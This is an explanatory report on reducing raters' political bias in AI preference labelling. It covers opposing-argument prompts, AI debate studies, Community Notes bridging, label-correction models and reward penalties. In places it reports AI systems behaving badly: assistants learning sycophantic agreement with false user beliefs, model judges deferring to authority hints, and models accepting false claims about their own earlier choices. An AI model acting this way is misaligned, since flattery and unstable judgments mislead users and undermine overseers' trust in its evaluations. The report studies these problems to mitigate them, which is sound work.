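If a project can't hide an answer's conclusion, it can instead make the rater think about the other side, an approach called counter-attitudinal pairing. Suppose a supporter of gun control reads that gun deaths fell 33% after a new law. The project could have the rater do one of three things:

- Ask themselves whether they would accept the same figure in an answer that argued the opposite.
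- Read the best argument against the answer, displayed next to it.
- Judge the answer alongside one written for an opponent of gun control, using the same standard for both.

### Would the same evidence be good enough for the other side?

Stafford (2017), in *How to overcome bias*, describes how Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated the 1979 death penalty experiment with two sets of instructions. One set told participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror. The other told them to ask at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

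The participants who tried to be unbiased showed the same bias as people in the original experiment. Those who imagined the opposite result did not give a higher rating to the study they agreed with. The researchers found a similar difference in a second experiment, about how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

The plain instruction may have failed because people don't think it applies to them. Two studies in *Bias in bias recognition* found that people see bias in others more readily than in themselves. A rater who already feels fair sees nothing to change when told to "be fair". More specific warnings may work better. Gemalmaz and Yin cite research by Hube and colleagues in which making crowdworkers aware of their own bias reduced it.

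Stafford takes the 1984 result as evidence that people want the truth but lack a method for finding it. But asking people whether they would have given the same rating also hints that the ratings should match, so some participants may have evened out their ratings without examining the studies differently. Lord and colleagues thought that telling participants to be unbiased was the more obvious hint about what the researchers wanted. That instruction didn't work, so a wish to please the researchers probably isn't the whole explanation.

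Equal ratings also don't show that people found more flaws. The rater from the earlier examples catches 30% of errors in agreeable answers and 60% in disagreeable ones. The question could lead this rater to check agreeable answers harder, so that both rates are 60%, or to go easier on disagreeable ones, so that both are 30%. Either way, the agreeable answer wins half of all comparisons and the bias seems to have gone. But when only one answer contains an error, the correct answer wins 80% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second. A project needs to plant errors to find out which happened.

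Psychologists have several explanations for why considering the opposite works, and some don't involve better checking. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024), people may split the difference between two possibilities, or become less certain and move toward the middle of the scale. They may also judge each possibility by how easily they can imagine it. A rater who moves toward the middle will produce labels that are less biased but also less informative.

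### Later tests of the technique

The psychologists Axt and To call "considering the opposite" a widely successful strategy. People become less overconfident about trivia answers when they list reasons why they might be wrong, and a similar exercise reduces the influence of an arbitrary starting number on their estimates. The technique also reduces hindsight bias, the feeling of having known a result all along. But other psychologists say the positive findings on debiasing techniques in general are often inconsistent and need independent replication.

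Some of the failures come from tasks that resemble labelling, in which participants judged whether a statement was reliable. In *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements* (2023), 150 students read a case file about alleged child sexual abuse. Those encouraged to consider that the statements might be fabricated were no more sceptical than the others. In other experiments, participants assessed a similar case after reading a letter that emphasised either the defence's or the prosecution's view. Their assessments leaned towards the side that had appointed them, and telling them to consider arguments for and against didn't eliminate this bias.

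The effect of considering the opposite can be small in business decisions. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports that it lowered inflated ratings of a supplier's costs from 6.21 to 5.75 but did not significantly change ratings of the supplier's service. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction. The effect on cost ratings would narrowly miss significance with the more common two-sided test.

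In one experiment that Axt and To describe, explaining an alternative reduced bias only if participants considered it plausible. A rater who thinks nobody could honestly oppose gun control may therefore get little from imagining the opposite result. The question put to raters should be about a specific piece of evidence, for example, "Would you accept a comparison of two years in one state if it showed that deaths had risen?"

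So far, these techniques have mostly just been proposed for labelling. A position paper in *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* recommends adapting them from psychology for crowdworkers and outlines an algorithm for choosing among them, but doesn't test any of them.

### Giving raters the other side's argument

Raters may not be able to think of a good opposing argument, so a project can supply one. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compares self-generated and supplied arguments in people who had read about a research study and then learned that it was invented. Some participants had to write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis, with one example to help them. Others received three ready-made arguments and spent time considering them. The researchers call the ready-made arguments counter-speech and present them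 as an effective way to weaken the false belief.

In many preference comparisons, though, the rater already has an opposing argument. In the gun-control example, answers A and B argue opposite sides, and the rater still checks only B. The rater would probably treat another general essay against gun control the same way as B. A specific criticism of A's evidence would be more useful, such as pointing out that a fall from 400 to 300 is 25%, not 33%. A general opposing argument adds more when both answers reach the same conclusion.

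Reading arguments from both sides doesn't guarantee a fair judgment. In one experiment, people considered many reasons for and against their position on a political issue. Most kept their original position and rated the reasons that supported it more favourably. Many of those who kept their position became more confident.

### Contact between workers with different views

Another worker is a cheap source of opposing arguments. In *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, Duan, Ho and Yin (2020) had American crowdworkers label political statements as factual or opinion. Of 331 workers, 101 worked alone and the rest formed 68 pairs with the same political leaning and 47 pairs with different leanings. Each member of a pair answered separately, then saw the other's answer and discussed it for up to two minutes before giving a final answer. Correct final answers earned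 a bonus.

The three groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.193), the researchers' measure of bias. Accuracy is a fairly rough measure of bias, because workers also make mistakes that have nothing to do with politics. With only 47 mixed pairs, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

In a second task, the researchers trained workers to tell apart two styles of computer-generated face, teaching some to use skin colour and others to use hair colour. Workers who were then paired with someone trained differently did slightly better than those who worked alone, although the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). They did no better than pairs with the same training (p = 0.956), so any benefit may have come from discussing the task rather than from hearing a different perspective.

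The chat logs suggest why. Workers exchanged an average of only 2.72 messages per political statement, and in the face task some never understood what their partner was looking at. The researchers didn't tell workers during the task whose answers were right, so workers couldn't learn that a puzzling partner was worth listening to. They also hadn't told workers that their partner might see things differently. Duan and colleagues conclude that workers need more help to understand each other. The experiments are evidence that a brief chat doesn't help much, but they aren't evidence against a carefully prepared opposing argument or a politically balanced panel whose members never talk.

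### One AI adviser or two

AI models can prepare opposing arguments for every item. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested this with 68 judges from an initial pool of 650. Half held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The researchers had 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers.

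In each session, the judge first gave an answer and a confidence rating. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time. The judge then gave a final answer with a written justification. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind.

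| Judges | Correct before and after two opposing advisers | Correct before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after a debate between two advisers than after a consultancy with one (p < 0.01). About three quarters of that advantage came from judges with mainstream beliefs, who became less accurate after a consultancy. Sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.2), and 2.7 points of it existed before the advisers said anything. A project therefore can't assume that debate helps raters on both sides of an issue more than a single adviser would.

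Debate also improved the match between judges' confidence and their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, for which lower is better and always reporting 50% confidence gets 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so their confidence ratings after hearing a single adviser were worse than a constant 50%.

Advisers in debates often pointed to evidence against the other side. Two language models analysed the transcripts, and each detected this in about 67% of debates, compared with 43–56% of consultancies. This fits the idea that a rater needs specific criticisms of an answer. But the experiment had no group that spent the same time looking up claims without an adviser, so it can't show that debate is better than ordinary fact-checking.

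### When a lone adviser is wrong

In consultancy sessions where the adviser was wrong, judges ended up correct 18.9% of the time when it shared their first answer and 49.3% of the time when it opposed that answer. At first, this looks like direct evidence of asymmetric scrutiny, with judges catching the adviser's mistakes far more often when they disagreed with it.

However, the judges started from different answers in the two cases. When a wrong adviser agreed with them, they had started out wrong, and when a wrong adviser disagreed, they had started out correct. Judges who ignored the adviser and never changed their minds would have ended up correct in 0% of the first set of sessions and 100% of the second, without checking anything. The 18.9% is how often judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer, and the 49.3% is how often judges who started out correct kept it.

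A fairer comparison is how often judges ended up on the adviser's side when it was right and when it was wrong:

| Adviser's position | Sided with a right adviser | Sided with a wrong adviser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the judge's first answer | 89.6% | 81.1% | 8.5 points |
| Opposite to the judge's first answer | 74.7% | 50.7% | 24.0 points |

Judges separated right advisers from wrong ones better when the adviser disagreed with them, which is what asymmetric scrutiny would produce. But judges who started with the right answer may have known more about the claim and been harder to mislead, which could also explain the result. The difference between 8.5 and 24 points is only borderline significant even if every session is treated as independent, and each judge took part in several. To measure uneven checking, the researchers would have needed to record what judges looked up,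 or plant the same errors in the arguments of agreeing and disagreeing advisers.

The same table contains a warning for any project that plans to show raters only the opposing argument. Half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when a wrong adviser argued against it. If an adviser always opposes the rater, and the rater starts out correct with probability $a$, these figures predict a final accuracy of

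$$0.493\,a + 0.747\,(1-a)$$

Opposing everything a rater believes raises accuracy above $a$ only if raters start out correct less than about 60% of the time. If they start at 80%, accuracy falls to 54%.

Two advisers offer some protection because each can expose the other's mistakes. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, 13% of those who were right before a debate were wrong afterwards, compared with 36% in consultancies. GPT-4o is an old model by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may be more persuasive whether they are right or wrong. The experiment doesn't show which side of a debate would benefit more.

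Telling people to be careful may not be enough to prevent bias. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people who saw an AI adviser's answer first appeared to become biased towards it, even under conditions designed to counteract this. A project should therefore show both arguments together, in random order, without first revealing which answer the adviser prefers. It should also vary the source of the arguments, because if one model writes them for every rater, its mistakes can bias all the raters in the same direction.

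### Settled facts

Giving two sides equal space can make a settled question look open. Even in debates, judges with mainstream beliefs changed 13% of their correct first answers to wrong ones, while correcting 43% of their wrong ones. At these rates, debate improves accuracy if fewer than about 76% of judges start out correct and reduces it if more do. On a fact that 95% of raters already know, accuracy would fall to 84%.

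The real loss would probably be smaller, because people should be harder to talk out of a fact they know well. In this experiment's debates, though, confidence alone made little difference. Judges who were very sure of a correct first answer gave it up 13.1% of the time, about as often as those who had little confidence in theirs (11.8%).

A project could avoid much of this problem by looking up settled facts, giving raters the results with their sources, and keeping debates for questions on which the evidence is mixed. But someone has to decide which facts are settled, and a person with strong opinions may want to treat a disputed claim as settled because it suits their side. People from both sides should make that decision, or the project should follow a written rule, such as requiring named official sources to agree.

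### Matched answers to opposite requests

Raters can also see the opposing case by judging the answers to two mirrored requests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company gave models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. The prompts in each pair requested the same kind of work from opposing perspectives, for example on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The tasks included essays, analyses and jokes.

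A grader then judged each pair of answers on three criteria:

- **Even-handedness:** whether the model helped with both requests to a similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether the answers acknowledged the other side's arguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declined either request.

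Four of the six models scored 94–97% for even-handedness, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, so the test doesn't show whether human raters would have judged the two sides equally.

A labelling project could show raters each answer alongside one that argues the opposite side. A rater who has just praised a pro-gun-control essay for citing three studies will find it harder to dismiss an anti-gun-control essay that also cites three. The rater could fill in the same form for both essays, with separate questions about evidence, completeness and errors, before giving an overall score. No one has shown that this makes raters check more evenly. A project could test it by using mirrored items to compare raters who see both answers with raters who see only one.

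Raters would also need a precise standard. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a disagreement between its two model graders over Llama 4, in which GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgments, while human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar comparison. The models' higher agreement doesn't prove that they were right, because two graders can share a bias.

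The even-handedness score also doesn't directly measure accuracy. Two answers of equal depth might score well even if one or both contained a false statistic. On settled facts, equally strong answers to both requests would be a fault. If one user asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another asks for evidence that they don't, an accurate assistant can't give both the same support. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but to stay accurate on every topic. A rater should likewise hold both answers to the same standard of evidence without expecting them to be equally strong.

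If a model grades the pairs, instructing it to resist bias may only partly work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested four simple ways to stop Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, from deferring to a hint from an apparent authority. A one-line warning worked best, but the hint still overturned some correct verdicts. The methods that prevented harmful changes often prevented even more of the helpful ones, in which the hint would have corrected a mistake, so a grader that changes its verdicts less often isn't necessarily more accurate.

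### What the extra time buys

The three forms take very different amounts of rater time. Each session with AI advisers took judges about 11 minutes and dealt with a single claim, whereas a long answer may contain dozens. At 11 minutes per judgment, having three raters judge each of 10,000 comparisons would take 5,500 hours. Asking raters whether they would accept the same evidence for the other side might add 30 seconds per judgment, or 250 hours in total. Matched answers fall in between, since the rater has at least one more answer to read.

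The brief question is worth trying first, even though the evidence for it is mixed, because it can do little harm beyond making raters less decisive. Debates make more sense for a small number of contested items that raters often get wrong at first and that a quick search won't settle. When a search would settle an item, a rater can look up several claims in both answers in 11 minutes, without the risk that a persuasive adviser will talk them out of a correct figure.

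## Choosing raters and correcting labels afterwards

Blinding raters and showing them opposing arguments both change what they see. A project can also change what it asks and pays raters to do, which mix of raters it uses, and how it turns their labels into training data.

### Reminding raters of their own bias

Hube and colleagues had crowdworkers label statements on controversial topics as biased or neutral. In 2018, they planned three ways to reduce the effect of workers' own biases on the labels: balancing the judgments of workers with different opinions, making workers aware of their biases, and giving less weight to strongly biased workers. Their experiment followed in 2019. According to Gemalmaz and Yin, workers more often called a statement neutral when they agreed with it, and *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) adds that the biased labels came from workers with strong opinions.

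*Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) describes two kinds of instruction that reduced the bias. One made workers aware of their possible biases, and the other asked them to consider how other workers might answer. This later account doesn't give the size of the reduction, so a project should test either instruction before relying on it.

The result may also not carry over to fact-checking. Whether a statement is neutral depends on its wording, so workers could improve their labels by applying one standard to both sides. But a rater who has missed a wrong date has to look it up to catch the error, so a reminder helps only if it leads to a search. The second instruction is also risky in a one-sided pool, because a rater who thinks about other people's answers may drift towards the majority's.

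A reminder for raters could be specific: "You told us you support gun control. Supporters may miss errors in answers that favour it, so check the figures in answers on both sides." The project could show the reminder to a random half of the raters and compare how many planted errors each half finds in answers on each side.

### Paying for accuracy

There is little evidence on the effect of paying raters for accuracy. Duan and colleagues offered a bonus for correct answers in their experiment on discussion between workers, but they offered it to every group, so the results don't show what effect it had.

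Paying raters for confirmed errors could help when their checking is sensible but uneven. In the earlier example, the rater who was 80% sure that gun laws reduce deaths skipped answer A because its 16% chance of an error was below the 20% that made a check worthwhile. That threshold would apply if a check took 20 cents' worth of time and the project paid $1 for each confirmed error. A bonus above $1.25 would make checking A worthwhile too. More confident raters need larger bonuses. A rater who is 95% sure sees only an 11.5% chance of an error in A and would need about $1.74.

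Raters who want one side to win may still pass up a bonus. A project could instead require them to give a source for every figure in both answers and pay them for the time this takes, which would avoid having to guess how large a bonus should be.

How a project pays raters also affects their labels. If it pays them for matching the majority, an opponent of gun control in a pool of supporters earns more by predicting what the supporters will choose. If it pays for every objection, raters will object to correct figures. Paying raters to find errors it has planted avoids rewarding agreement with the majority, because the project already knows the answers. Deducting a small amount for each false alarm reduces unfounded objections.

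### When opposing raters cancel out

Hiring raters from both sides is the first of the three remedies that Hube and colleagues planned. Its effect depends on how the project combines the labels. The table shows results for the raters from earlier sections, who catch 30% of errors in agreeable answers and 60% in disagreeable ones, assuming they work independently. In the first two columns of results, only one answer contains an error, and in the last both do.

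| Who votes | Correct answer wins if it favours gun control | Correct answer wins if it opposes gun control | Pro-control answer wins if both contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporter | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Three supporters | 90% | 72% | 72% |
| Two supporters and one opponent | 85% | 79% | 58% |
| 25 supporters | over 99% | 94% | 94% |

Replacing one of three supporters with an opponent narrows the gap between the first two columns from 18 points to 6. Adding more supporters eventually narrows it too, because each is right more often than wrong, so the majority is more likely to be right as the panel grows. But when neither answer is better, a large panel's majority almost always picks the answer its members moderately favor. A project should therefore keep every vote, because recording only the winner in these cases would train the reward model toward a score gap of about 2.7,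 compared with 0.6 if it kept them all.

Large panels do worse than a single rater when most raters share a mistake they rarely catch. If each rater picks the correct answer 45% of the time, a majority vote of 25 raters picks it only 31% of the time.

Pooling the errors that raters find works better than counting their preferences. Two supporters together find 51% of the errors in pro-control answers and 84% of those in anti-control answers. A supporter and an opponent together find 72% of the errors in each kind of answer. Pooling also collects false objections, so someone has to confirm each error before it counts.

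Political balance can be hard to achieve. Hube and colleagues describe an earlier project on political bias in which most of the crowdworkers were moderates. A politically balanced panel can also share other blind spots. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* cites research in which 39 crowdworkers and 72 scholars judged how closely related two concepts were, and the two groups' labels differed significantly.

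### Counting agreement between opponents

Simple counts can mislead when a crowd chooses what to challenge. Gemalmaz and Yin cite research suggesting that confirmation bias may largely explain why most of what users flag as misinformation comes from popular and largely reliable news sources.

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X that began as Birdwatch, uses a different rule. Users write short notes with sources on misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The scoring method, which its designers call bridging, gives more credit to a note when people who have usually disagreed in the past both find it helpful. Leaving out some detail, it explains each rating as a sum:

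$$\text{rating} \approx \text{average} + \text{rater's generosity} + \text{note's score} + (\text{rater factor} \times \text{note factor})$$

The method estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone. The last term accounts for support that comes from only one side, and the note's score is the support that remains. In practice the rater factor aligns closely with political ideology, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it. Since the method has no data on raters' politics, partisan rating must be common enough to produce a pattern in the ratings.

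Suppose 80% of raters have a factor of −1 and 20% have a factor of 1. The first group rates note X at 1.0 and the second rates it at 0.2, while both rate note Y at 0.7. A simple average gives X 0.84 and Y 0.70. If the raters are equally generous, bridging gives X a score of 0.6 and a factor of −0.4, and gives Y a score of 0.7 and a factor of zero. Bridging therefore ranks Y above X, however many more raters join the first group.

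In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested fact-checking notes written by a language model, live on X, from November 2025 to January 2026. Their system searched the web, decided whether it had enough evidence, and published 1,614 notes, which X labelled as AI-written. They compared these with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

On average, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all marked a higher share of the AI notes as helpful. In a model that allowed for differences between individual notes and raters, this advantage was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. In a version with a continuous rater factor, the predicted advantage falls to zero at about 0.55 on the right and is negative beyond that.

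The two kinds of note also faced different conditions, because the AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it. Its notes therefore usually appeared later and gathered fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker kept only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored higher (0.21 versus 0.18). Raters' tags suggest that they found the AI notes more neutral in language and better sourced. These results are evidence of broad approval, but the researchers measured helpfulness, not whether each note was correct.

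A bridging rule rewards approval from both sides rather than accuracy, so it will pass an error that everyone believes and reject a true correction that one side resents. It also needs a lot of data, because it pulls every note's score towards zero and only a large number of ratings can overcome the pull. Half of the human notes had at least 51 ratings, yet only 18% of human notes and 13% of AI notes reached the threshold for public display. A labelling project with three votes per comparison could not use the method directly. It could use bridging on a small set of contested items that many raters judge, or ask raters from both sides to confirm error reports.

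### Estimating opinions from the labels

Gemalmaz and Yin's method tries to recover the right label when raters' opinions have affected their votes. It applies to yes-or-no labels where people tend to give one label to material they like, as when their workers called agreeable statements factual. The chance that a rater gives this favourable label is

$$P(\text{favourable}) = e^{-a\left[(1-p)(s-c)^2 + pz\right]}$$

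Here $s$ is the statement's position on a scale from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), and $c$ is the rater's. The true label $z$ is 0 if the statement deserves the favourable label and 1 if it doesn't. A rater with $p = 1$ responds only to the true label, and one with $p = 0$ responds only to the distance between $s$ and $c$. A larger $a$ makes favourable labels rarer overall.

Suppose $a = 2$, $p = 0.5$ and the statement is an opinion ($z = 1$). A rater who fully agrees with it wrongly calls it factual $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the time, and a rater at the opposite end of the scale does so $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of the time. If the statement is in fact factual, the rater who agrees always calls it factual, but the opposed rater does so only 37% of the time. An opponent of a factual statement is therefore exactly as likely to call it factual as a supporter of an opinion is to call that opinion factual.

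Suppose two liberals call a fully conservative statement an opinion and one conservative calls it factual. A majority vote would label it an opinion. Under the model, if the statement is factual, the probability of these three labels is 0.63 × 0.63 × 1, or 0.40. If it is an opinion, the probability is 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.37, or 0.28. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the statement has a 59% chance of being factual. The method gives the liberals' votes less weight because they would probably have called the statement an opinion either way.

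The software estimates $s$, $c$ and $p$ from the votes. It starts with guesses, calculates the probability of each true label, adjusts the guesses to make the observed votes more likely, and repeats these steps up to 1,000 times. It doesn't need a survey of raters' politics or any known answers.

On the 12 gun-control statements described earlier, the method almost always beat majority vote and six other ways of combining labels, and its lead grew with the number of workers. But with so few statements, getting one more right or wrong changes accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. The political bias in those labels was also weak when the researchers analysed all the statements, so the better results may have come partly from something else the model captures.

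Gemalmaz and Yin then simulated 25 workers who each labelled 100 items:

- The method's lead grew as workers became more biased.
- It was largest when workers' views were widely spread or polarised. When most workers leaned one way or were moderate, the method only matched the best alternatives.
- When workers gave favourable labels very readily ($a = 1$), it did worse than VI-BP, an existing method that doesn't model workers' opinions.
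- When they gave favourable labels rarely ($a = 5$) and their views were balanced, simple majority vote could be the best choice.

The researchers generated this data from their own formula, which gives their method an advantage it wouldn't have with real raters. The second result is also discouraging for the pools whose labels most need correcting. If nearly every rater in a pool supports gun control, the votes contain little information to separate a bad anti-control answer from an unpopular one.

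Preference comparisons need a different formula, because they have no single favourable label. A project that has surveyed its raters could add a term for opinion to the Bradley-Terry rule:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = r_A - r_B + t\,d$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the rater agrees only with A, −1 if the rater agrees only with B, and 0 otherwise. The project fits $t$ along with the scores, then trains the assistant on the scores alone. In the example where 80% of raters support gun control and the answers are equally accurate, the ordinary rule gives the pro-control answer a lead of 0.14, and adding the extra term reduces that lead to zero.

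This correction removes the average lean but can't reveal errors that nobody found. It also treats a sincere difference in values the same as a missed mistake. If every rater is on the same side, $d$ is the same for all of them, so the software can't separate the lean from a real difference in quality.

### Penalising agreement during training

A developer can also leave the labels alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would stop training from making an assistant agree with false beliefs more often than it did before. Their solution subtracts a penalty from the score of each agreeing answer:

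$$\text{penalty} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

As before, $\beta$ is the optimisation strength, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. When agreeing answers all score 0.24 higher than correcting ones, the penalty is 0.24 at any strength and keeps agreement at 50%, when it would otherwise rise to 77%. In the earlier case with a rare but excellent correction, the penalty is 0.82 at a strength of 1 and zero at a strength of 3, where training already reduces agreement.

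The penalty only prevents an increase, so an assistant that endorsed a false belief 90% of the time before training would still do so 90% of the time afterwards.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation and may not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts. This keeps the average rate of agreement steady, but the rate can still change on individual prompts. Suppose agreeing answers lead by 0.48 on half the prompts and have no lead on the rest. With a penalty of 0.24 and a strength of 5, average agreement stays at 50%, but it rises to 77% on the first half and falls to 23% on the second.

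Both versions apply only to prompts with a false premise, so the developer has to know which premises are false. Penalising agreement everywhere would teach the assistant to contradict users who are right. On a contested question, such as whether a particular gun law would reduce deaths, the developer may not be able to safely mark any premise as false. The penalty also doesn't correct for raters who scrutinise their own side's answers to a neutral question less, since the user has expressed no view to agree with.

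The other requirement is a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest a language model as judge, a small trained classifier, or a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations). Agreement can be hard to recognise when a user only implies a belief or an answer endorses it through selective framing. Training will then favour any agreement the detector misses. In the first example, if the detector misses one agreeing answer in five, agreement rises from 50% to 59% at a strength of 5, and to 75% at a strength of 10.

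Papadatos and Freedman tested the idea in 2024. According to Shapira and colleagues, the pair subtracted an agreement signal from the reward, and sycophancy fell when they used the corrected reward to choose the best of several answers. Choosing among finished answers is an easier test than training, because during training the assistant can learn new ways of agreeing that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their own version and leave open how well it would preserve the other benefits of preference training.

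### Replacing the raters with models

Shapira and colleagues believe their analysis supports using feedback from explicit rules or model judges, which might avoid inheriting raters' biases. A model can look up every figure in both answers without getting tired or annoyed. Requiring it to do so removes much of the opportunity for uneven checking.

The problem can return if the model judge chooses what to look up. A judge that puts an 80% probability on one conclusion and has a limited number of searches faces the same choice as the rater who checked only answer B. It may have learned that probability from one-sided text or from earlier raters' labels. Model judges can also favour agreement without a human rater, as one of the three judges did when Gaebler and colleagues had models apply Anthropic's constitution.

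Models' verdicts are not always stable either. In 4–33% of cases, six of Wu's 15 models accepted a false statement about which answer they had chosen. Models did so more often when their original preference was weak.

Wrong labels do more damage on close pairs than on clear ones. Wu reversed 30% of the labels used to train a small reward model. The model's preferences flipped on 40% of pairs when the reversed labels were on the closest pairs, and on 23% when they were on the clearest. A project that uses model judges should therefore send close pairs to several different judges. Running one model 25 times is not a substitute for using different judges, because the copies are likely to miss the same errors.

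Neither Wu nor Gaebler and colleagues planted matching errors on both sides of an argument, so their results don't show whether models check disagreeable answers harder. That test is easier to run on models than on people, because a model can judge each version of a mirrored pair in a new conversation, with no memory of the other. The project can ask for the model's own view of the claim in a separate conversation. The test still needs several models with different views, or many topics, because with one model and one topic, the error in the answer the model disagrees with might happen to be harder to find.

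A project could also use a model to find errors and let people make the final judgment. The notes on X show that a model can write corrections that raters with different politics find helpful, although right-leaning raters saw little advantage over human notes. People may still accept a model's mistakes. Many of the judges did so when Rahman and colleagues gave them a single wrong adviser. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) warn that asking people to review AI suggestions can trigger cognitive biases that make their work worse. The project should therefore mix some false error reports in with the real ones, and compare how often raters accept them for answers they agree with and for answers they disagree with.
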